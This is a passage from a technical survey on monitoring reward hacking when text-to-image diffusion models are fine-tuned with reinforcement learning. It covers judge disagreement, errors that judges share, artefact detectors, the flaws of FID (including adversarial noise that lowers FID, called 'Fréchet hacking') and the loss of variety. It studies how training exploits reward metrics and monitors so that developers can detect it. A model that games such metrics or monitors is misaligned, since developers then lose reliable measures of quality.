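| Reference model | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 |
| Step 680 | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 |
| Step 920 | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 |

GenEval prompts do not ask for the details that the pictures lost, so Wang and colleagues dropped alignment from the formula for GenEval and averaged only coherence and style. The corrected score falls from 0.476 at step 680 to 0.464 at step 920. If they had kept alignment, it would have risen slightly instead, from 0.507 to 0.509.

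Dropping the rating was reasonable, but the paper bases the decision on how hacked models behave. A developer with a new reward does not know in advance which ratings will rise with hacking. Those that measure nearly the same thing as the training reward are the most likely to, so it is safest to exclude them before the run starts. Prompts that ask for a setting, a mood and small details would also make the alignment rating more informative.

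With the revised formula, the corrected score of the Flow-GRPO run on GenEval began to fall after about 100 GPU hours, while the GenEval score was still rising at 340 hours. Wang and colleagues write that the corrected score reflects the trend of reward hacking but cannot measure its degree precisely.

### Disagreement about single images

Averages over a checkpoint do not show which images earned a suspicious reward. He and colleagues look for these images during training with a measure of disagreement between the training reward and a set of auxiliary reward models:

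U(x) = w(training reward of x) − average of w(auxiliary score of x)

Here w is the share of images in the batch that score lower than x. Turning scores into ranks allows comparison of rewards with different scales. If an image has a higher OCR reward than 95% of the batch, but outscores only 30% on the Aesthetic Score and 40% on ImageReward, then U = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. A high U means the training reward ranks the image much higher than the auxiliary models do.

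He and colleagues use the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as auxiliaries because both take little compute. Only the images with the highest U, at first the top 10%, receive the KL penalty, so the rest can move away from the reference model freely. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) took a similar approach earlier, subtracting a penalty based on the variance among several normalised rewards. Variance rises with disagreement in either direction, whereas U is high only for images that the training reward ranks too high.

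After 600 steps of training on the OCR reward, plain GRPO without a penalty scored 0.93 on that reward and 8.11 on HPSv3. The complete method, which also updates the reference model and rewards variety, scored 0.92 on OCR and 9.75 on HPSv3, compared with the reference model's HPSv3 score of 9.70. Without the variety reward, the scores were 0.91 and 9.22, so selecting images by disagreement accounts for only part of the improvement.

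The paper lists the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among its "unseen" metrics, although its method uses them to select which images receive the penalty. After training on GenEval with the complete method, both scores were higher than the reference model's, while HPSv3 had dropped from 9.70 to 9.27 and PickScore from 22.40 to 22.34. This is the expected pattern if selecting images with two judges mainly protects what those judges measure. But CLIPScore, which was not used in the selection, also rose, from 28.2 to 29.4.

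U is more useful for finding suspicious images than for deciding when to stop training. Without ties, every judge's ranks have the same average, so the average of U over the batch is always zero. If all the images become over-saturated together, their ranks may not change. He and colleagues adjust the penalised share according to the average U of recent batches, but under their formula this average can change only when some scores are tied. A developer could instead rank new images against a fixed set from the reference model to detect a shift in the whole batch, though He and colleagues did not test this.

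### Errors that judges share

Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose each judge's error is c + u, where c is shared by all judges and u is specific to each. An image that raises c raises every judge's score. If the u terms are independent and have equal variance, averaging K judges divides the variance due to u by K but leaves c unchanged.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) formalizes this argument for the case where several judges score each candidate and the one with the highest average is chosen. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt is harmless because it does not change the ranking. But if the judges share an error that varies between responses, it can be exploited no matter how many judges are averaged. The paper cites experiments with language models in which such errors survived averaging. The same limit applies to any average of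 image judges, including the gold score in the GRPO-Guard experiments.

Image judges may share errors because of how they were built and trained. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the Aesthetic Score uses CLIP's features, and ImageReward builds on BLIP, a related network. All four were trained on human choices or ratings, so they may have learned some of the same preferences.

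They are also wrong often enough that they could share many mistakes. In the comparison by Liu, Yang and colleagues, reward models based on CLIP or BLIP correctly predicted human choices in 65% to 71% of cases, averaged over four test sets. UnifiedReward and HPSv3, which are built on different vision-language models, reached 73% and 75%.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that three scores rose together when Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on PickScore, without a KL penalty. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41, the Aesthetic Score from 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, had found that models trained this way produced near-identical pictures across seeds. Judges that score one image at a time cannot detect this repetition. The higher scores may still reflect a real improvement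 in each picture, so they do not prove that the judges share an error.

Scores from related judges sometimes diverge. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that HPSv2.1 often rises while other reward metrics and visual quality get worse. The paper studies training that follows the gradients of a reward model, which may find patterns that raise one network's score but not the scores of others, even related ones. Bright colours and centred subjects are harder to catch by comparing judges, because several judges may score them highly.

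There is little direct evidence that image judges make correlated errors. Hong and colleagues found that many judges are weak at spotting structural flaws, but they report only each judge's totals, not whether the judges failed on the same pairs. A developer can check for shared errors by running the judges on a few hundred labelled pairs. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of the pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9%. If both are wrong on the same 25%, the second judge adds little protection.

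Such a check needs reliable labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that noise in the quality measure creates a false common error. Estimating each judge's error by subtracting the same noisy human rating from its scores adds the same noise to every estimate, so the judges seem to fail together even when their real errors are independent.

Saturation is another shared weakness. Yu and Lu found that PickScore barely distinguishes images from strong open models. This matters for monitoring as well as training, because a nearly constant score gives little warning. *HPSv3++* (2026) finds that HPSv3, which learned mostly from older generators, sometimes gives high scores to poor or off-topic images and low scores to good ones from newer models. As reinforcement learning progressed, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

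*HPSv3++* interprets this fall as the reward model losing the ability to tell images apart, but the images were also becoming more alike, which would narrow even a perfect judge's scores. The spread of scores from the paper's new reward model rises from 1.23 to 2.67, but that model was explicitly trained to increase the spread within groups, so the rise is not independent evidence that it judges better. Its accuracy in predicting human choices is more convincing evidence, at 9.8 percentage points above HPSv3 on HPSv3's own test set and 5.5 points above it on GenAI-Bench.

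### Artefact detectors and vision-language judges

General preference scores often miss broken hands and merged objects, so several groups have built judges to detect specific faults. *ArtifactLens* (2026) adapts vision-language models to this task with only hundreds of labelled images. Its tests are limited to artefacts in human bodies. The detector could therefore be useful for monitoring portraits, but the tests give little evidence of whether it would catch faults in other objects, such as a bent racket or a map that has turned into a banner.

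*SalArt-VQA* (2026) tests how well 20 vision-language models detect artefacts in images and answer questions about them, using 950 images and 3,681 multiple-choice questions written by people. The model with the highest detection rate flagged 99.37% of the images with artefacts, but answered all four questions about the artefact correctly for only 53.26% of them. It may therefore flag an image for the wrong reason, such as a defect that is not there. Models that found most artefacts also tended to report artefacts in clean images, while models that flagged fewer images missed real artefacts.

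For monitoring, both kinds of error matter. Let p be the share of images with artefacts, h the share of those that the detector flags, and a the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = h · p + a · (1 − p)

If the share of images with artefacts, p, changes while the detector's hit rate, h, and false-alarm rate, a, stay the same, the share of images flagged changes by (h − a) times as much. Suppose artefacts increase from 10% to 30% of images. A detector with h = 0.99 and a = 0.60 flags 64% of images before the increase and 72% after. One with h = 0.70 and a = 0.10 misses more artefacts but shows a larger change, from 16% to 28%. A constant false-alarm rate is tolerable when comparing checkpoints, but the comparison becomes misleading if the rate rises with a change of style. For example, if a detector starts to flag every cartoon, a harmless shift towards illustration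 will look like an increase in artefacts.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides the faults according to what a judge needs to see. Garbled text that nobody asked for is visible in a single image, so the detector checks each image separately. An unwanted drift towards photorealism is hard to recognise from one image because the prompt may allow it, so the detector compares the new image with one the frozen reference model made from the same prompt.

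The paper uses these detectors as extra rewards, but the same comparison would work for monitoring. However, Qwen3.6-27B produces all the verdicts and also scores the checklists that serve as another training reward, so its errors can affect both the reward and the safeguard. A held-out monitor would need a different model, and its verdicts could not be used in training.

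## FID: the distance between two sets of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a comparison set. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. FID evaluates the generated images as a group, unlike judges that score one image at a time.

### The formula

The calculation starts with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. For each set of images, the mean μ lists the average value of every feature. The covariance Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. With g for the generated images and c for the comparison set,

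FID = ‖μ_g − μ_c‖² + tr(Σ_g) + tr(Σ_c) − 2 · tr[(Σ_c^½ Σ_g Σ_c^½)^½]

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The symbol tr means the sum of a table's diagonal entries, so tr(Σ_g) and tr(Σ_c) are the total variances of the two sets. The last term depends on how well the two covariances match. When the covariances are identical, this term cancels the two variances. If the means are also equal, FID is zero.

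With a single feature, the covariances are just the variances σ_g² and σ_c², and the last term becomes 2σ_gσ_c. The formula then reduces to

FID = (μ_g − μ_c)² + (σ_g − σ_c)²

*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis, 2026) saves computation by adding up this simpler expression over all the features. The sum ignores how the features vary together.

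Suppose the one feature is colour saturation, and the comparison set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Generated images | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the comparison set | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| More saturated, equally varied | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Equally saturated, less varied | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally saturated, more varied | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A shift in style, a loss of spread and a gain in spread can all give the same FID. Reporting the mean term separately from the rest requires no extra computation and distinguishes a shift in style from a change in spread. To tell whether the spread shrank or grew, a developer also has to look at the variances.

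FID also uses only means and covariances. If half the pictures were nearly grey (3) and half were garish (7), their mean would be 5 and their standard deviation 2. FID would be zero if the comparison set had the same mean and standard deviation, even if most of its pictures were close to 5.

FID is also weak because it pools the images for all prompts. In the example, differences between prompts might account for 3 of the variance of 4, and differences between seeds for the other 1. If the model then drew the same picture for a given prompt whatever the seed, the standard deviation would fall only from 2 to √3, about 1.73, and FID would be about 0.07. A complete loss of variety across seeds would therefore raise FID far less than a one-point shift in saturation, so this variety has to be measured prompt by prompt. FID also wouldn't change if the model swapped the pictures for two prompts,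 because the set of images would be the same.

### Photographs or the reference model

FID roughly measures realism when the comparison set contains real photographs. If the set contains the reference model's own images instead, FID measures drift, which is how far fine-tuning has moved the outputs.

The distance to photographs and the drift can move in opposite directions. Suppose photographs have an average saturation of 5 and the reference model's images an average of 6, with equal spread. Before fine-tuning, the distance to photographs is 1 and the drift is 0. If fine-tuning lowers the average to 5, the distance to photographs falls to 0 while the drift rises to 1. Raising the average to 7 instead also gives a drift of 1, but the distance to photographs rises to 4.

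A rise in FID does not prove reward hacking. A developer who wants bright illustrations may be happy with an average of 7, even though both distances have risen. Training with a KL penalty ideally produces the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β), so some drift is intended.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to photographs in *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* and write that some increase in FID should be expected. This does not follow from the formula alone, since the reward could also favour the reference model's more photographic images, but their experiments are consistent with it. They trained a one-step version of the SDXL generator on PickScore and measured FID against photographs from the COCO dataset. Lowering τ, their equivalent of β, raised PickScore from 22.6 to 23.8 and FID from 16.3 to 22.2.

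However, a higher reward does not account for all of a rise in FID. The method estimates the reward's gradient by denoising a partly noisy image several times. When it made one estimate in one denoising step, instead of four estimates in four steps each, PickScore, the training reward, was also 22.6, but FID was 24.1, a difference of 7.8 between the two models.

*Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) made an early comparison of FID between methods at the same reward, which was the size of the compressed image file. Its method had a much lower FID than DPOK, the method of Fan and colleagues. Its FID was also lower than that of the model before fine-tuning.

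### FID as a monitor during training

FID can detect severe damage. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained the generator SiT on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising. SiT takes a category, such as a dog breed, instead of a prompt. FID rose from 8.30 to 34.26, and the images for each category became nearly alike and contained strange rainbow patterns. This damage is obvious without a metric, so the harder test is whether FID helps to choose between checkpoints that all look plausible.

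In 2024, Jia, Nan and colleagues used it for that purpose in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*. Their method, LaSRO, fine-tunes generators that need only one or two denoising steps. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, up to 5,000, and plotted FID against ImageReward, the training reward. They computed FID against MJHQ-30K, a curated collection of images in ten categories. For each method, they reported the ImageReward of the checkpoint with the lowest FID. For LaSRO this was 0.998, up from 0.781 before fine-tuning.

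This rule gives a definite answer, but it assumes that the model with the lowest FID is the best. If the developer wants a style that differs from the comparison set, FID may rise from the start, and the rule will choose the first checkpoint. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that FID does not always agree with human judgement, and also inspected images when tuning the learning rates.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) gives the clearest account of using FID to decide how long to train. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a fast student model to imitate a slower teacher. Both models start from the same noise and prompt, and the reward is the similarity of their finished images, as measured by networks such as CLIP. Although this reward isn't based on human preferences, the student can exploit it in the same way as one that is, by changing the image in ways that those networks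 barely detect.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the teacher, most of the improvement came in the first ten epochs. Image quality under the similarity rewards peaked between epochs 12 and 17 of 20, but the rewards stayed high or kept rising after that. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued one run to 50 epochs, structured artefacts had appeared by epoch 35, and the reward did not penalise them.

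They therefore chose the training length by monitoring FID on a small set of images whose prompts they kept out of both training and the final evaluation. They chose 20 epochs for Stable Diffusion and 100 for a smaller model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. They made this choice once for each model and reported the last checkpoint of every run, which leaves less room for lucky results than picking the checkpoint with the lowest FID in each run.

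The ImageNet curve supports their choice. FID was about 27 at epoch 60 and 18.5 at epoch 100, then changed by less than 1.5 over the next 100 epochs. But this plateau doesn't show that FID can detect a decline in image quality. They did not run the same sweep for Stable Diffusion, where the artefacts appeared, so the evidence of damage there is visual. It is unclear how soon FID would have risen.

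Another of their experiments shows that FID can miss a large loss of variety. They trained all the weights of the ImageNet student with a loose clipping limit, in two runs that differed only in the random seed. Coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image close by in feature space, was 0.81 in one run and only 0.44 in the other. Yet the two FID values averaged 29.78 with a standard deviation of 0.85, so they were only about 1.2 apart. Better settings gave an FID of about 19, so FID did show that both runs were poor, but the small gap between them gave little sign that one model had collapsed.

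### Better images with a worse FID

Distance to real images can also rise because the generated images get better. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, without fine-tuning. Lee and Pak raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, which generally improves the images, and used ImageReward to check that it did. They then computed FID against six comparison sets, generating one image for each image in each set.

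They also measured precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie within the region the generated images cover. Precision mostly reflects the quality of individual images, and recall reflects variety. R² is the share of the variation in FID that each one accounts for on its own:

| Comparison set | FID as images improve | R² with precision | R² with recall |
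|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | Falls | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Falls | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| MJHQ-30K | In between | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet | Rises | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K | Rises | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| COCO | Rises | 0.676 | 0.833 |

Lee and Pak fitted a regression line for each set and tested the hypothesis that all six slopes were equal. They rejected it whether they measured quality by the number of steps (test statistic 44.3, p < 0.001) or by ImageReward (90.9, p < 0.001).

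They attribute the differences to how tightly each comparison set clusters in feature space. Density, measured using the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour, accounted for 71% of the variation in the slopes when they used the number of steps and 55% when they used ImageReward. The number of directions over which the features spread accounted for 66% and 53%, respectively.

These percentages come from only six datasets and mostly reflect the difference between the two face datasets and the other four. Among those four, density does not predict the trend well. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and ImageNet, but its trend was more favourable. The evidence that the trend depends on the comparison set is therefore stronger than the evidence that density explains why.

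For reward fine-tuning, the difference between precision and recall matters most, because fine-tuning often makes single images better but the whole set less varied. FID against a broad set such as COCO may then rise as variety falls, even if people like each image more. FID against a concentrated set such as FFHQ, which contains only faces, mainly follows precision and may not reflect that loss. Lee and Pak recommend concentrated sets, which is reasonable for judging the quality of single images but risky for detecting collapse. They did not test fine-tuned models, and they used an automatic judge to measure quality.

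Comparisons between finished models show the same conflict. In the evaluation by Wu and colleagues, SDXL with 50 denoising steps had an FID of 15.9 on COCO, and FLUX.1-dev had a much worse 24.8. But FLUX.1-dev scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and the Aesthetic Score, and reached 0.67 on GenEval against SDXL's 0.55. The first four metrics may all favour polished pictures, but that would not explain the better result on GenEval, which tests counts, colours and positions.

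### Noise and sample size

Even with a suitable comparison set, small changes in FID may be due to chance. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same SiT model 25 times with different random seeds, then generated ten sets of images from each trained model. FID averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.137 between sets of images from the same trained model, and 3.2 times as large, 0.438, between the averages of separately trained models.

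The smaller figure matters when a developer compares two checkpoints of one run. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.137, or about 0.19, so chance alone would rarely produce a change above 0.4 at this level of FID. These numbers are for sets of 50,000 images, and smaller sets would give noisier measurements.

The larger figure matters when a developer compares two training methods or two values of β. Dufour and colleagues recommend training with several seeds and treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Since 1.3% is the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, and a gap slightly above their threshold is still weak evidence. Larger models and longer training did not reduce the relative spread much, and it stayed between about 1% and 2%.

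Their models were trained from scratch, so these figures may not apply to fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can be much noisier. In the ReDiF experiments on ImageNet, FID averaged 18.60 with a standard deviation of 1.63 across seeds, or about 9% of the mean, although some of that variation came from the smaller image sets.

Small samples also bias FID upward, and averaging the scores from many small samples does not remove this bias. Each estimated mean is slightly off, and because the formula squares the difference between the means, these errors add to FID instead of cancelling out. For n generated images, the error in their mean adds tr(Σ_g)/n on average. The covariance is harder to estimate than the mean, since 2,048 features have 2,098,176 distinct variances and covariances. The ReDiF teacher for ImageNet has a published FID of 1.36, but it scored 13.74 under Tighkhorshid and colleagues'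 protocol, which used 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images.

This bias matters when comparing checkpoints because it depends on the model. The term tr(Σ_g)/n shrinks as the images become less varied, so small samples give a collapsing model a slight advantage. Dufour and colleagues cite a proof by Chong and Forsyth that the bias differs between models, and that sampling noise alone can reverse their ranking. They also cite evidence from Parmar and colleagues that the resizing method and JPEG compression can change FID as much as a claimed advance in the field. A developer should therefore keep the number of images, the prompts, the sampler settings and the file format the same at every checkpoint.

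### Replacing the Inception features

Inception-v3 learned its features by sorting ImageNet photographs into categories, so those features may not capture what makes a picture good, such as a well-formed hand. Dufour and colleagues cite Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who found that a generator can lower its FID by matching the mix of ImageNet categories in the comparison set, without visibly improving its images. Dufour and colleagues also cite Stein and colleagues, who found that FID rates diffusion models more harshly than human raters do.

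Stein and colleagues recommend features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels. Another alternative, CMMD, uses CLIP features and replaces the Fréchet formula with a distance that does not assume bell-shaped distributions. DINOv2 seems safer for monitoring reward fine-tuning, because a distance based on CLIP may miss the same flaws as CLIP-based rewards such as PickScore.

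The trend still depended on the comparison set when Lee and Pak repeated their tests with DINOv2's better features in place of Inception's. Density then accounted for 83% of the differences in slope, more than with Inception. Replacing the Fréchet formula with a kernel-based distance did not remove the dependence either.

### When FID becomes the reward

Several groups now train on FID itself, hoping to reward variety as well as quality. But FID is calculated for a whole set of images, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for particular images. Li and colleagues keep a pool of generated images, replace a random 1% with new ones from the same categories, and use the negative FID of the altered pool as the reward for the new images. Baran and colleagues instead calculate how much worse FID would be without a given image, so an image gets a positive reward if it brings the set closer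 to the comparison set.

FIDgrad, by Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, uses the rate at which FID falls when an image gains a little weight in the generated set. With one feature, an image with value z earns

reward(z) = −2(μ_g − μ_c)(z − μ_g) − (1 − σ_c/σ_g) · [(z − μ_g)² − σ_g²]

The first part rewards images that move the mean in the right direction, and the second rewards those that correct the spread. Suppose the comparison set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the generated images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. An image at 4 then gets a reward of 7, because it lowers the mean and widens the spread. But an image at −5 gets 142, even though it is five standard deviations below the comparison mean and unlike almost anything in the comparison set, because an outlier widens the spread much more. The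 reward changes as the generated set changes, which limits this incentive, but an image can still get a high reward without being realistic.

FID is no longer an independent check once a model has been trained on it. Measuring the same distance with other image features can show how much of the gain is real. Li and colleagues trained SiT on their FID reward and lowered FID by 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77. The distance measured with DINOv2 features, which they did not train on, fell by 28%, from 230.39 to 164.88. This is good evidence that the images moved closer to real photographs in general.

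Erbach and colleagues obtained a more lopsided result. They left the image generator unchanged and trained a second network to choose the order in which it fills in parts of the picture. The system can also erase and redo some parts. As a check, they used a combined Fréchet measure over five feature spaces that the reward did not use:

| Order of filling in | Parts redone | FID | Five other feature spaces |
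|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 4.09 | 13.69 |
| Random | 32 | 3.80 | 12.82 |
| Learned | 0 | 2.78 | 13.28 |
| Learned | 32 | 2.70 | 12.47 |

When no parts were redone, the learned order lowered FID by 32% but the other measure by only 3%. The scales differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but most of the gain seems specific to Inception features. The learned order with no parts redone also has a much better FID than the random order with 32 parts redone, but it is worse on the other five feature spaces.

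A reward based on FID does not guarantee variety either. Baran and colleagues combined such a reward with CLIPScore and HPSv2 to train LlamaGen-B, which builds images from discrete tokens. Precision rose from 0.74 to 0.82 while recall fell from 0.61 to 0.54. FID still improved, from 7.06 to 6.31, because the gain in fidelity outweighed the lost coverage. In two larger versions of the model, recall did not change.

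*AdvFD* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that FID can fall without the images improving. It optimised a single pattern of noise only to reduce FID, then added it to every image. The noise moved the images' Inception features closer to those of real photographs, lowering FID from 3.31 to 2.56, but made the images plainly worse by covering them with visible artefacts. The paper calls this "Fréchet hacking".

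*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) trained generators directly on Fréchet distances and reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet with a one-step model. The model with the best FID was often not the best-looking one, and models trained with more modern features looked better but had a worse FID. The best generators now have a lower FID than real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, yet their images are still clearly distinguishable from photographs. Once a generator's FID is lower than that of real photographs, lowering it further is not evidence that its images are more realistic.

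## Variety across images of the same prompt

A judge that scores one image at a time cannot detect repetition, and a repetitive model can even get a higher average score than a varied one. Suppose one model draws the same excellent picture with all 64 seeds, while another draws 64 different pictures, a few of them slightly weaker. The first model gets the higher average, even if the judge scores every image accurately.

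When FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, is computed over many prompts together, it barely changes if the images of each prompt lose their variety. Developers therefore have to compare images of the same prompt with each other.

### Why average reward favours one picture

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the problem in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They prove that, without restrictions on the model, the distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring image, since any other image can only lower the average. The proof does not assume a flawed reward, so a more accurate single-image reward would not prevent the collapse. They illustrate it with a version of SDXL trained on PickScore by back-propagation. For the prompt "An astronaut riding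 a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the original SDXL produced six different poses and backgrounds from six seeds. With the same seeds, the trained model scored well on PickScore but lost that variation.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how training gets there. They divide the images of a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or kinds of lighting. If mode k has share w_k and average reward r_k, then under idealised training

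dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − average reward over all modes)

For two modes, log(w₁/w₂) therefore grows at the constant rate r₁ − r₂, so a reward lead of 0.01 is enough to eventually drive out the second mode, even if people like both equally. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the average-reward objective, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

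Most of the loss of variety probably happens early in denoising. In DiverseGRPO, Liu and colleagues let images share their first few denoising steps and then separate, and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those steps because the sampler adds the most noise then. Strengthening the constraint on early steps and giving a bonus to images from small clusters raised variety by 13% to 18% at matched quality. Jena and colleagues had already used the same idea without retraining, with a sampler that follows the reference model more closely in the early steps and the fine-tuned model in the later ones.

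### Measuring variety

The usual measure relies on DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. It responds to layout, pose and content as well as colour and texture. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers z, scaled to length one, and the distance between two images is 1 − z_i · z_j. For n images of one prompt,

variety = average of (1 − z_i · z_j) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

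The result is zero if all the images are identical. Developers then average it over prompts.

Suppose a prompt for a dog in a park allows two compositions, a close-up and a wide shot. Two pictures with the same composition are 0.1 apart on average, and two with different compositions are 0.5 apart. If a share w of the pictures are close-ups, a random pair is mixed with probability 2w(1 − w), so

variety = 0.1 + 0.4 · 2w(1 − w)

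An even split gives 0.30, a model that draws 90% close-ups gets 0.17, and one that draws only close-ups gets 0.10.

Four images per prompt are enough to track average variety over a few hundred prompts, but finding out which prompts have collapsed takes dozens of images each. With 90% close-ups and four images per prompt, the estimate for a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is too large to be useful when the true value is 0.17. Averaging over 256 such prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.006. For a single prompt, even 64 images leave a standard deviation of 0.024. A GRPO run already generates a group of images for every prompt, so a rough estimate requires only the DreamSim computation. However, training often uses different sampler settings from the finished model, so estimates from training images are not interchangeable with estimates from the finished model.

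A low average does not show what kind of variety is missing, and a high one can come from mistakes, such as generating a cat for a dog prompt. The measure is therefore only useful alongside a check of quality and prompt match.

### Comparing methods at the same reward

Variety usually falls as the reward rises, so comparing methods after equal numbers of steps favours those that learn slowly, because they have lost less variety. Even runs of the same method progress at different speeds. Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium three times with identical settings, and the runs reached a GenEval score of 0.95 after 100, 160 and 210 steps. A matched-reward comparison instead uses the first checkpoint from each run that reaches a chosen reward.

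Their study, the most thorough comparison of this kind, tests Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), which add a term to each image's reward that depends on the other images. DFR-DS rewards an image for its DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. DFR-MMD and DFR-FD also pull the images towards those of the reference model. DFR-MMD does this by comparing the compressed images that the generator works on, and DFR-FD uses a Fréchet distance. All three build on RAM, a fast method with a penalty β for moving away from the reference model.

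Passaro and colleagues checked the training reward every 10 steps. For RAM and DFR, they counted a threshold as reached only if all three training seeds reached it. Each selected checkpoint then drew 256 prompts with the same 64 starting noises. They computed variety for each prompt, as well as the Fréchet distance between the model's 64 images and the reference model's 64. These are the averages at a GenEval score of 0.95:

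| Method | Fréchet distance per prompt | Variety, GenEval prompts | Variety, DrawBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (GenEval 0.63) | – | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| DFR-DS | 114.6 | 0.218 | 0.233 |
| DFR-MMD | 111.2 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| DFR-FD | 111.0 | 0.199 | 0.231 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 | 0.214 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 0.208 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114.3 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
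| RSM | 132.8 | 0.142 | 0.183 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144.4 | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| AWM | 158.9 | 0.095 | 0.132 |

Every method reduced variety, by between 28% (DFR-DS) and 69% (AWM), although all of them had about the same training reward. The reward curve is therefore a poor indicator of how much variety is left.

With only 64 images per prompt, small-sample bias greatly inflates the Fréchet distances, so they can only be compared with one another. Even then, they are a poor substitute for measuring variety. Flow-GRPO and DFR-DS have almost the same Fréchet distance from the reference model, but variety is 0.155 for Flow-GRPO and 0.218 for DFR-DS.

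The ranking of the last four methods is less certain, because each has only one checkpoint, and RSM's checkpoint scored 0.94 rather than 0.95. Across the three RAM runs with β = 1, the Fréchet distance had a standard deviation of 16. DFR-DS has an advantage on variety because it trained on one of DreamSim's networks and the table uses another, and both learned from human similarity judgements. DFR-MMD uses no such network, so its smaller gain is more independent evidence.

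RAM reached the 0.96 score threshold on all three seeds only with β = 2, where its variety was 0.174. The DFR versions had a variety between 0.193 and 0.225 at the same score. Because the table matches methods on reward, it leaves out settings that never reach the threshold, such as RAM with β = 4. It therefore doesn't show how much variety a developer could keep by accepting a lower reward.

A developer who tests only general prompts can miss most of a loss of variety. When Passaro and colleagues trained RAM on the OCR reward with β = 2, variety on prompts that asked for text halved, from 0.258 to 0.128. On DrawBench, a set of general prompts, it fell only from 0.274 to 0.245.

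In the first 30 steps of the RAM run with β = 1, ImageReward, which was not part of training, rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on GenEval prompts, while variety fell from 0.30 to 0.18. Variety then changed little, although the runs needed 157 steps on average to reach 0.95. Measuring variety only late in training would therefore miss most of the fall.

### Preference mode collapse

Variety can also disappear across prompts that explicitly ask for different things. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "preference mode collapse" for models that converge on a narrow range of high-scoring images, for example in a single style or with constant over-exposure. Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four aspects:

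- **Identity:** the average similarity between faces generated for people of different ages, ethnicities and features.
- **Style:** how much of the range of real paintings the model covers when prompts name 27 art styles.
- **Layout:** how little the positions of objects overlap between images of the same prompt.
- **Tone:** the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast when prompts ask for different levels.

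Only the layout score compares images generated from the same prompt. The other three scores mainly show whether the model still follows instructions to vary its images. A model could score well on those three and still produce the same picture every time it is given a particular prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1. Lower is better for identity, and higher is better for the rest:

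| Model | HPS-v2.1 | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

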